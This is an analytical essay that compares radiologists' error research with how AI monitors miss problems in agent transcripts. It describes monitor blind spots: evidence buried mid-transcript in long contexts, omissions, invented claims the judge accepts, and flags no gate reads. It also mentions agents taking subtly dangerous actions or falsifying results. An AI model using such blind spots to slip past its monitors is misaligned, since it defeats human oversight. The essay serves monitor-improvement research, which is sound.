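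People can't reliably report afterwards where they looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

The proportions also change with the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are less common when radiologists look for lung cancer on CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of thin slices. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. The three categories are therefore more useful than the 1978 percentages, which shouldn't be applied to other tasks without new measurements.

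The best-known example of a recognition failure comes from a 2013 study by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla across five slices of the final case. Twenty of the 24 didn't report the gorilla, although it was easy to see for anyone who knew it was there. Eye tracking showed that, on average, those 20 spent nearly six seconds on the slices with the gorilla and looked directly at it for about a third of a second. They were looking for small, round, white spots, which the gorilla didn't resemble.

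Radiologists have objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that a tumour is possible. Wu and Wolfe accept this and describe a fairer test, in which untrained observers searched for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything from three broad categories, such as animals or fruit. The observers found the specific pictures easily but missed over 30% of the items in the broad categories, even though they knew to look for them.

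Expertise seems to offer little protection against missing the unexpected. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed an unexpected object in plain view. Because the studies were few and small, the true difference could be considerably larger, or there could be none.

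### When one finding hides another

A radiologist who has found one abnormality is less likely to find a second one in the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" because they first assumed that someone who finds an abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking.

Kevin Berbaum and colleagues worked out the standard test in the 1990s. They took chest X-rays that contained an abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated nodule added. The nodule was the only difference, so if radiologists found the original abnormality less often in the copies, the nodule was the cause.

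In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a similar test that requires no medical training. They hid semi-transparent faces, some obvious and some faint, in photographs of forests. Sixty untrained participants found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48% of those that appeared with an obvious one. For 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 69% to 50%.

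Stopping early explains part of this. When the untrained participants missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Those who usually searched longer after a first find also found more of the faint faces. But participants had to average 30 seconds per picture, and this time pressure may encourage people to stop early. Berbaum's radiologists had no such limit in the original experiments. They spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one and still missed more.

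Adamo and colleagues describe two other explanations. A first find may prime people to look for similar things, or it may use up attention and memory that they need to find a second. Both have some support. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first. In simpler displays, they missed fewer when the experimenters removed the first target once it was found. No single explanation covers all the results.

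Berbaum's group also asked whether finding one abnormality makes a second harder to distinguish or makes radiologists less willing to report it. In the early studies, which used film, detections fell while false alarms stayed the same, which suggests the second abnormality was harder to distinguish. In later studies of digital chest X-rays, both detections and false alarms fell, so the first find had apparently made radiologists less willing to report anything more. Researchers don't know why the pattern changed.

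### What a hospital's collected errors leave out

Experiments show what can cause a miss, but not how often each cause operates in a working hospital. Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, classified about 1,270 errors that radiologists at a US Army medical centre had discussed at case conferences over eight years. Brady gives the main categories:

| Kind of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Abnormality visible but not reported | 42% |
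| No further search after a first finding | 22% |
| Abnormality seen but attributed to the wrong cause | 9% |
| Abnormality outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image | 7% |
| Uncritical reliance on an earlier report | 6% |
| Earlier images not consulted | 5% |
| Inaccurate or incomplete patient history | 2% |
| Correct report did not reach the referring doctor | 0.08% |

Kim and Mansfield had no eye-tracking records, so their largest category probably mixes nodules that the radiologist never looked at with nodules that the radiologist considered and dismissed. Similarly, a report that mentions one abnormality and omits another doesn't prove that the radiologist stopped searching after finding the first.

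The sample is a bigger problem. It includes only errors that someone discovered and brought to a conference, so the table leaves out misses that nobody found. The last row has only one case and probably undercounts lost reports, because radiologists who meet to discuss images have little reason to bring up a report that was correct.

According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, radiologists also missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 196 cases, or 30%. A second look by someone who has the same habits, or who has the first report at hand, is not an independent check.

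Routine peer review also misses many errors. In the American RADPEER programme, radiologists grade their colleagues' earlier reports. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that such programmes record far fewer disagreements than blinded studies, in which readers can disagree in 30% of cases or more. Some researchers attribute the gap to reviewers' reluctance to criticise colleagues. Routine work also includes more normal images, which give reviewers fewer chances to find a miss, and readers in research studies have to record a wider range of findings. A low disagreement rate in routine review is therefore weak evidence that readers miss few findings.

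### Interval cancers as a test of AI

A randomised trial can compare screening methods by their interval cancers without anyone judging whether each cancer was visible earlier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. In one group, AI sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so cancers that no reader could have seen should be about equally common in both.

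Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
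| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could lie between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. That met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

A trial of this size can't distinguish an AI system that halves the misses among interval cancers from one that changes nothing. If 20–25% of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI were misses, there were only about 20 misses, and halving them would have removed about ten interval cancers. The actual difference between the groups was eleven, but chance variation in the number of cancers that nobody could have seen could produce a difference that large.

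The detection rate rose significantly with AI, mostly because radiologists using it found about 76 more cancers at screening. The group without AI had only eleven more interval cancers, which leaves a gap of about 65. Chance may explain some of the gap. Most of the rest probably consists of cancers in the group without AI that had not been diagnosed by the end of the follow-up. If cancer was equally common in both groups, the detection rate without AI was closer to 63% than 74%. Some of the undiagnosed cancers may grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and whether they count as misses depends on the purpose of the screening.

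### Which methods need old records or a later truth

The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Records needed | Later truth needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading of the same image | The image and the first report | No, but it shows only disagreement |
| Look-back review | The image and the first report | Yes |
| Interval cancer rate | Date and result of each screening | Yes, for everyone who had a normal result |
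| Search, recognition and decision | Eye movements during the reading | No, if the researchers already know where the abnormality is |
| Added nodule | None from earlier patients | No, because the researchers put it there |

A company can keep its agents' transcripts as a hospital keeps its images. It has one advantage over a hospital, because a language model can re-read an old transcript without knowing what happened next, provided that neither its instructions nor its training data reveal the outcome. Finding out later what was missed is harder. This can take years, as in the Swedish trial, which enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and reported on interval cancers in January 2026. A company may also never discover a subtly falsified experiment, whereas an untreated tumour usually causes symptoms eventually.

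## What do AI monitors miss, and why?

AI monitors miss some problems because the transcript contains no evidence of them. Radiologists reviewing old images set aside similar cases, cancers that left no trace, because nobody could have reported them. In other cases the transcript does contain the evidence, but the monitor overlooks it among harmless text, doesn't notice that something is missing, or reads the faulty passage and accepts it. A monitor can also notice a problem but record it where nobody will act on it.

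### When the transcript cannot reveal the problem

Suppose several companies share an AI service, and a user at one company asks it for the delivery address on file. The service replies with an address that belongs to another company's customer. A monitor that reads only the request and the reply can't detect the leak, because the question is ordinary and the address is plausible. It would also need the user's true record, or a second run of the same request with the other company's data changed, to check whether the reply changes.

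In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) calculates the best score that any monitor could reach from a single transcript. That score depends on the total variation distance (TV) between clean and violating transcripts. Any rule that sorts transcripts into two groups puts some share of the clean transcripts and some share of the violating ones in the first group. TV is the largest difference between those two shares that any rule can produce. It is 0 if clean and violating transcripts look exactly alike, and 1 if every transcript could only be one or the other.

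A monitor makes a division of this kind when it approves some transcripts and flags the rest. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its detection rate, H, and its specificity, which is one minus its false-alarm rate, F:

balanced accuracy = ½(H + 1 − F) = ½ + ½(H − F)

H − F is also the share of clean transcripts in the approved pile minus the share of violating ones, so it cannot exceed TV. Therefore:

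balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

This limit holds for any monitor, however capable. If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 20 percentage points, so a monitor with 1% false alarms must miss at least 79% of violations.

Xu then measured how far real monitors fall below the limit, which Xu calls the oversight gap. Nine language models judged replies that stated one of 40 kinds of personal detail. In the hardest version, the correct and leaked values came at random from the same small pool, so TV was exactly 0 and no monitor could beat chance. All nine models scored about 50%. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, and TV was 1. The models averaged 60.9% on this version and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value was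 on the list for that field scored 100%.

Most of this gap came from the monitors' instructions. When Xu added a rule to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the nine models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The rule made no difference when TV was 0, which suggests it didn't reveal the answer. Xu has no explanation for the remaining 16 points. Newer models may waste less of the evidence than the nine tested, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, although Xu found no sign that the stronger of the nine did better.

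When one transcript is not enough, a monitor needs both more information and a rule for using it. Xu varied the two separately, using leaks that a single transcript could not reveal:

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor had to imagine a second run) |
| A real second run, with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
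| The user's true record (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking the models to imagine the second run failed because they usually just repeated the value they had already seen.

A precise rule can also cause misses. In another test, the replies mentioned a second personal detail in passing, and either detail could leak. Monitors told to compare only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks in the passing one. Similarly, the radiologists searching for lung nodules overlooked a gorilla. When Xu told the monitors to react to any difference, they caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

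### What the monitor sees matters more than which model it is

Often the missing evidence is a document that nobody gave the monitor. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that the passages it found didn't say. One of the passages gave a price per square foot. A judge that read only the answer found no error in three attempts, but it flagged the answer when it also had the passages.

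Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it was less accurate without the document than the cheapest judge was with it.

However, balanced accuracy can improve even as misses increase. When judging news summaries without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged about 84% of the false sentences and 31% of the correct ones. When a monitor lacks the evidence, its verdicts depend on how readily it flags in general, which varies widely between models. On leak cases that were impossible to judge, Xu found that Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the violations, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81%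 of the clean sessions. Both models could have answered that they were unable to verify the case, but the models tested did so only 12.6% of the time on average.

Giving a monitor the wrong document can make it look more sensitive than it is. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with one from an unrelated question, the judge found 76% of the errors, compared with 61% when it had no source. It also made 20.9 false complaints per correct answer instead of 12.4, so it was probably finding more errors by complaining more. These figures depend on a small language model that decided whether each complaint matched a known error. Kumar and colleagues also made numerical predictions before their experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested held, so their measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

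Many companies check customer-service agents by giving a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this set-up on a simulated refund desk by planting one fault at a time in correct transcripts. Four kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same transcripts at exactly the same rates, so its flags did not distinguish faulty transcripts from clean ones. When the same model could read every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean transcripts.

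### When long transcripts bury the evidence

A monitor may be unable to read the whole transcript because it is too long. *TRAIL* (2025), a test of how well models find errors in the records of AI agents, included records about twice as long as several models of the time could accept. Newer models accept far more text, but they still miss more errors as the text gets longer.

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger point out that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They took transcripts in which an agent does something subtly dangerous and added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity to the beginning. Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than they did without the added text. In Anthropic's own test, harmless text also lowered its monitor's detection rate.

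The action's position in the transcript mattered as well as the transcript's length, and monitors did worst when the action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, a model that gave its verdict without first reasoning caught only about 5% of cases. Reasoning usually helped. The models could recognise obvious attacks when the transcript ended immediately afterwards, so in those cases they were able to identify the attack but missed it in the longer transcript.

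Martin and Roger adjusted each monitor's instructions to keep false alarms on clean transcripts below 2%, but they did not measure the rate precisely, so their test, like Anthropic's, can't separate lower discriminability from a stricter threshold. *Paranoid Monitors* gives some evidence that discriminability falls. In a simulated bank-transfer task, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher average suspicion scores than malicious ones once the text passed 30,000 tokens. Lowering the threshold would not correct this reversal. Monitors that first extracted the relevant facts and then judged them gave malicious transcripts the higher average scores.

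Studies of naturally long transcripts find a similar decline:

- *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Judges that compared two transcripts at once declined most steeply, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.
- *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked seven models to find the step that caused an agent to fail, and their average accuracy fell as transcripts grew.
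- *AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined the longest quarter of its transcripts. Length harmed models' ability to find the first error more than their ability to judge individual steps. The most advanced models were generally more robust.

The effect of length is hard to isolate in natural transcripts because longer tasks also contain more mistakes. In 50 failed transcripts, *TRAJDEBUG* counted 381 errors, of which only 50 were decisive, and the agents later repaired many of the others. A judge that fails to pick the decisive error may still have found several real ones. The experiments with added text can isolate the effect of length because they keep the problem the same.

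Averages can also hide large differences between models. Xu gave seven monitors a second run and a comparison rule, then lengthened the transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. Only two monitors got worse, by up to 39 points, and the other five held steady or improved, but the average score fell smoothly. Nothing in the two monitors' results on short transcripts had predicted the decline.

### When the problem is something missing

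AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Published audits have found that more than half of their errors are omissions, such as leaving out an allergy the patient mentioned. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can catch such omissions by comparing the note with the consultation transcript.

Researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The error was a removed fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in 202. They then measured how often a judge rated the faulty copy below the correct note, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on removed facts.

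In practice a judge sees one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. Two of the designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the correct notes. The other six flagged notes with omissions at nearly the same rate as correct notes.

Fox and colleagues think the judge has more trouble detecting omissions than added falsehoods because an omission leaves no text to examine. The judge can check an added sentence against the transcript, but when asked whether anything is missing, it has nothing specific to check. They cite *AbsenceBench* (2025), which found the same weakness outside medicine. Models were far worse at identifying deleted text than inserted text, even with the original and edited documents side by side.

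One judge already in commercial use missed most omissions, and its instructions were not the main reason. Its prompt said that omissions were not errors, but when that line was deleted, the detection rate went from 16% to 13%. A direct instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 26%. False alarms stayed at 12% throughout. Asking the judge eight times and having software rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable detector either.

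The methods that worked best made the judge list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and a single long prompt caught 36.9% with 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, especially when the note left a fact out of one section but mentioned it in another, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion relied on.

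An important limit on these results is that the model had to answer without reasoning first in all eight designs. The single long prompt was close to useless under that restriction but became one of the two best methods when the model could reason first. A second family of models, which did reason, caught about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms in one design, but it too was much better at spotting added or altered facts.

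In an agent's transcript, an omission might be a test that the agent never ran or a failure that its final report leaves out. Results from Mohammadi's refund desk suggest that monitors can catch omissions when they have a list of required steps. The step-checking judge, which had the desk's written procedure, flagged all 50 refunds that skipped the eligibility check, including 25 in which the missing step was the only fault. Most agent tasks have no such complete procedure, so a monitor would have to work out what should have happened.

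### When the monitor reads the problem and accepts it

The same judge was much worse at checking what the agent told the customer. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the final reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged one of them, an apology that promised a voucher, in all 8 cases, but it flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

Few of these misses happened because the judge failed to read the sentence. By a keyword count, the judge discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 misses, and in 11 of them it mentioned the invented claim and accepted it. It may have focused on whether the agent followed the procedure and treated the reply as a formality. The result comes from four sentences and one fairly small model, so the exact rate means little for other monitors.

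*C2-Faith* (2026) describes a similar pattern in judges of step-by-step mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a step did not follow or contradicted something earlier when it caught a fault, and that the step followed directly when it missed one. It more often accepted faulty steps with routine phrases such as "let" and "substitute", and more often caught those with concrete mathematical expressions it could check.

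Judges can also fail as Laubrock's models did, by containing the right information but giving the wrong answer. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) gave 50 models pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better on the surface. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels only 46% of the time. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations agreed 85% of the time, or 69% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

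Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that extracting information from a model doesn't prove that the model used it. The advantage also disappeared on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time. Monitors usually read one transcript at a time, so this kind of failure may explain fewer of their misses.

### When the monitor notices the problem but nobody hears about it

A model can also avoid an error without telling anyone. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), language models played judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The error reached only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but the models openly corrected it in 9% of cases, or 25% when their instructions said this was their duty. Some of the silent models may not have noticed the error, since they could have relied on the correct record or remembered the real case.

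*Catching One in Five* provides the most detailed evidence from a company's own product, an ordering agent for food and drink businesses that was tested with a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated conversations in which customers changed their orders, mentioned allergies or cancelled. The judge scored each conversation on the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation. It could also add a written note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.

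Human reviewers read the same conversations as the automatic system. In one batch they found nine recurring kinds of problem, of which the system caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. Because the samples are small, the true detection rate could be from 6% to 55% in the first batch and as high as 14% in the second. Judging by the conversation numbers, the larger batch seems to include the smaller one, so the results are probably not independent.

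The judge had not been silent. This is what happened to its notes in a set of 220 conversations:

| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Judge reviewed the conversation | 220 |
| Judge wrote a note about a suspected bug | 125 |
| Note described a problem with the shopping cart or the order confirmation | 114 |
| Judge filed that problem under "brand voice" | 113 |
| Gate failed the conversation | 0 |

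The reports got lost in two ways. With no heading for carts or confirmations, the judge put nearly all of these problems under tone of voice, where an engineer looking for ordering faults would be unlikely to find them. More importantly, the gate never read the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. The zero in the last row therefore says nothing about the judge's ability to detect problems. A perfect judge would have produced the same result. (A gate that flags nothing also defeats the usual statistical correction for missed cases, which a later section covers.)

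The paper concludes that the judge often detects the defects but the system discards its notes. This is probably right in part, but the notes are weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody checked each one against the human findings. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations and between them found defects in 16 (20%), while the judge wrote notes on 57% of its conversations. Unless the human reviewers missed many defects, many of the notes were false alarms, and connecting them directly to the gate would have blocked many good conversations.

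Some defects were also hard for the judge to notice in the first place. It did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and worst when the evidence was spread across several turns. For example, a customer might confirm an order after asking two unrelated questions, and the agent would lose track of which order they meant. The generated conversations included many such cases by design, so the system might catch a larger share of defects with real customers. The study covered only one agent and one brand, so it can show how reports get lost but not how often this happens elsewhere.

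### How far the comparison with radiology goes

Radiologists' categories of search, recognition and decision cover some but not all of these misses. The last column lists an experiment that could help identify each kind of miss.

| Kind of miss | Closest category in radiology | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence outside the transcript | None (the cancer left no trace on the image) | Add the missing record or a second run |
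| Evidence buried in a long transcript | Search | Show the monitor the relevant passage alone |
| Omission | None | Give the monitor a list of what should be there |
| Faulty passage accepted | Recognition or decision | Ask directly about that passage |
| Problem noted but not flagged | Decision, or a report that never reached the doctor | Compare the monitor's notes with its verdicts |

The radiology categories require the abnormality to have a location, so that researchers can check whether the radiologist looked there. An omission has no location, and neither does a problem that exists only as a difference between two runs. A problem spread across several turns has more than one location.

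Even when a problem has a location, a language model has no gaze to track. It processes all of its input, so it can't fail to look at a passage the way a radiologist can fail to look at part of a lung. If we call a miss in a long transcript a search failure, we mean only that the model catches the same problem when there is less text around it.

Telling recognition failures from decision failures is even harder. Researchers can read a model's internal activations, which provide more evidence than the length of a radiologist's gaze, but activations only show what information is present, not whether the model used it. The model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its verdict, much as people are poor at remembering where they looked.

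The experiments in the table can change the behaviour they are meant to explain, as happened when radiologists had to describe their search aloud. If a monitor catches a problem when asked about the right passage, it may have failed to find the passage the first time, or it may have read the passage but not flagged it until the question suggested something was wrong.

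## Why do people miss more when problems are rare or an automated aid stays silent?

People still label the test cases for an AI monitor, review its flags, and sometimes check transcripts it did not flag. Real problems are rare in most of this work. In the earlier example of a monitor that raised 1,100 flags, 9% of the flags, or about one in eleven, were real. Among the unflagged transcripts, the rate of real problems was somewhere between one in 100 and one in 100,000. Experiments show that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

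### The prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) that false alarms fell as misses rose, and the same pattern appears in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who read cervical cancer tests.

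People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees agents delete files might still miss the rare agent that falsifies a result.

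*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published error rates.

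| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, and so should have missed less there. A changed threshold explains only part of the gap in misses. If d′ had stayed at 1.37, accepting 27% false alarms would have cut misses from 30% to about 22%, still well above the laboratory's 12%. The rest could reflect closer attention in the laboratory,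 or chance, since there were only 50 cancers.

### Why one large reading study found no effect

Gur and colleagues (2003) tested the same question with chest X-rays. Fourteen readers looked for three kinds of abnormality at five levels of prevalence, from 2% to 28%. The area under the ROC curve did not change significantly with prevalence.

This result conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because the area under the curve stays the same when a reader only becomes more or less willing to report. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur's team later re-analysed the readers' confidence ratings and found that they had shifted in a surprising direction. As lung nodules fell from 21% of cases to 2%, average confidence that a nodule was present rose from 52.6 to 57.6 in cases with one and from 15.4 to 20.1 in cases without. With a fixed cut-off for reporting, these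 readers would have missed fewer nodules when nodules were rare.

Readers may have used the rating scale differently in sessions with few clear abnormalities, but the study can't show whether their decisions in a clinic would have shifted too. A later experiment changed only how many abnormal images 22 radiologists expected to see. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, they searched differently but were no less accurate.

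*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Low prevalence made people much less willing to report a target, with a standardised effect of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). It had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from non-targets, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

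Feedback after every case made the shift larger. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from such feedback that they were right to report nothing, which may strengthen the habit. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people got feedback. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks do the opposite. When a category becomes rare, they start counting milder cases as examples of it. Reviewers of AI transcripts seldom learn whether a case they dismissed was a real problem, so their standards could drift in either direction.

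### A higher threshold or a shorter search?

The leading explanation of the prevalence effect, from Wolfe and Van Wert, involves two thresholds. One is the criterion, which sets how much evidence a person needs before reporting a problem, and the other sets how long they search before giving up. Rarity could raise the criterion, shorten the search, or both.

A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms and make people reject more of the targets they look at. Giving up early should make "nothing here" responses faster and leave more targets unexamined. Researchers have found all four effects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked at the rare targets they missed. When they did look at a rare target, they were more likely to reject it than they were to reject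 a common one.

Attempts to correct the problem also help explain it, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect, but people may not keep searching while they wait. Showing people which areas they had not yet looked at didn't help either, but it also didn't make their searches more thorough, so we can learn little from it about how many misses stopping early causes.

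The prevalence effect disappeared when experimenters asked which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. People often picked the real target when there was one. Another team then added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, and the effect came back. People had already selected an item by then, so stopping the search early can't explain the errors at the second step, but a stricter criterion for calling the item a target can.

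Becker and colleagues add a third possibility, that rarity weakens the pull of target-like features on a person's attention. They mixed extra trials with known targets into a search task, and people found more of the rare targets. Eye tracking showed no change in the criterion or in the number of items people inspected. Their eyes went more readily to items that looked like the extra targets. (The next section covers fake threats, which use the same idea at airports.)

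Dewis and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that people's minds wander when nothing turns up. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked, after a quarter of the trials, whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering improved it little. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that prevalence probably also has a direct effect, because the margins were small and earlier research suggests such an effect.

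Another reason for caution is that, in their data, low prevalence was clearly linked to more reported mind wandering only on trials that contained a target. People don't know before searching whether a trial has a target, so boredom should affect both kinds of trial. Finding a target may have brought people's attention back, or they may have judged how attentive they had been partly by whether they had found anything.

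Mind wandering is related to the vigilance decrement, an older finding that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. Most of that research used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas an X-ray or a transcript stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Radiologists may still get worse late in a session, according to a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*. The researchers would expect a larger decline in clinics, where disease is rarer, if vigilance or prevalence caused it, but the decline might not occur there at all if readers were only adapting to the test.

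### Why adding more reviewers may not help

Companies often ask several people to label the same case and take the majority verdict. This assumes that their errors will cancel out, but they won't if the rarity of problems pushes everyone towards the same error.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with images of white blood cells. They first re-analysed an experiment in which students classified cells as cancerous or not, knowing the proportion of cancerous cells in advance but getting no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. Telling people the base rate can apparently produce a strong prevalence effect even without feedback.

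Majority votes of up to seven students raised the miss rate. If each person independently misses a problem 51.1% of the time, a majority of three misses it 51.7% of the time and a majority of seven 52.4%. If each person missed it only 40% of the time, a majority of seven would miss it 29% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, so it helps only if most people would notice the problem on their own.

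Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on those. The researchers made 20% of these images cancerous for some groups and 50% for others. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

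When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the others. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, and the two kinds of error were much more evenly balanced. The feedback images had changed how users judged the remaining images, even though the true prevalence among those was the same in both conditions.

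The researchers also tried correcting the probabilities afterwards. They used the images with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, in this formula:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The researchers fitted the formula first to each person, then to the average of nine people's corrected answers. These are the results with 20% feedback, counting anything above 50% as a report of cancer:

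| Source of the label | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

The correction probably worked as intended, even though it made individuals miss more cancerous cells. The middle of the uncorrected ranges implies a d′ of about 1.5. Consider an observer with that d′ who treats both errors as equally bad and so wants the fewest total errors. By the formula for the best criterion given earlier, this observer should miss about 58% of the cancerous cells at 20% prevalence and have a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is close to what the corrected individuals did. The uncorrected individuals missed fewer cancerous cells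 than this observer would.

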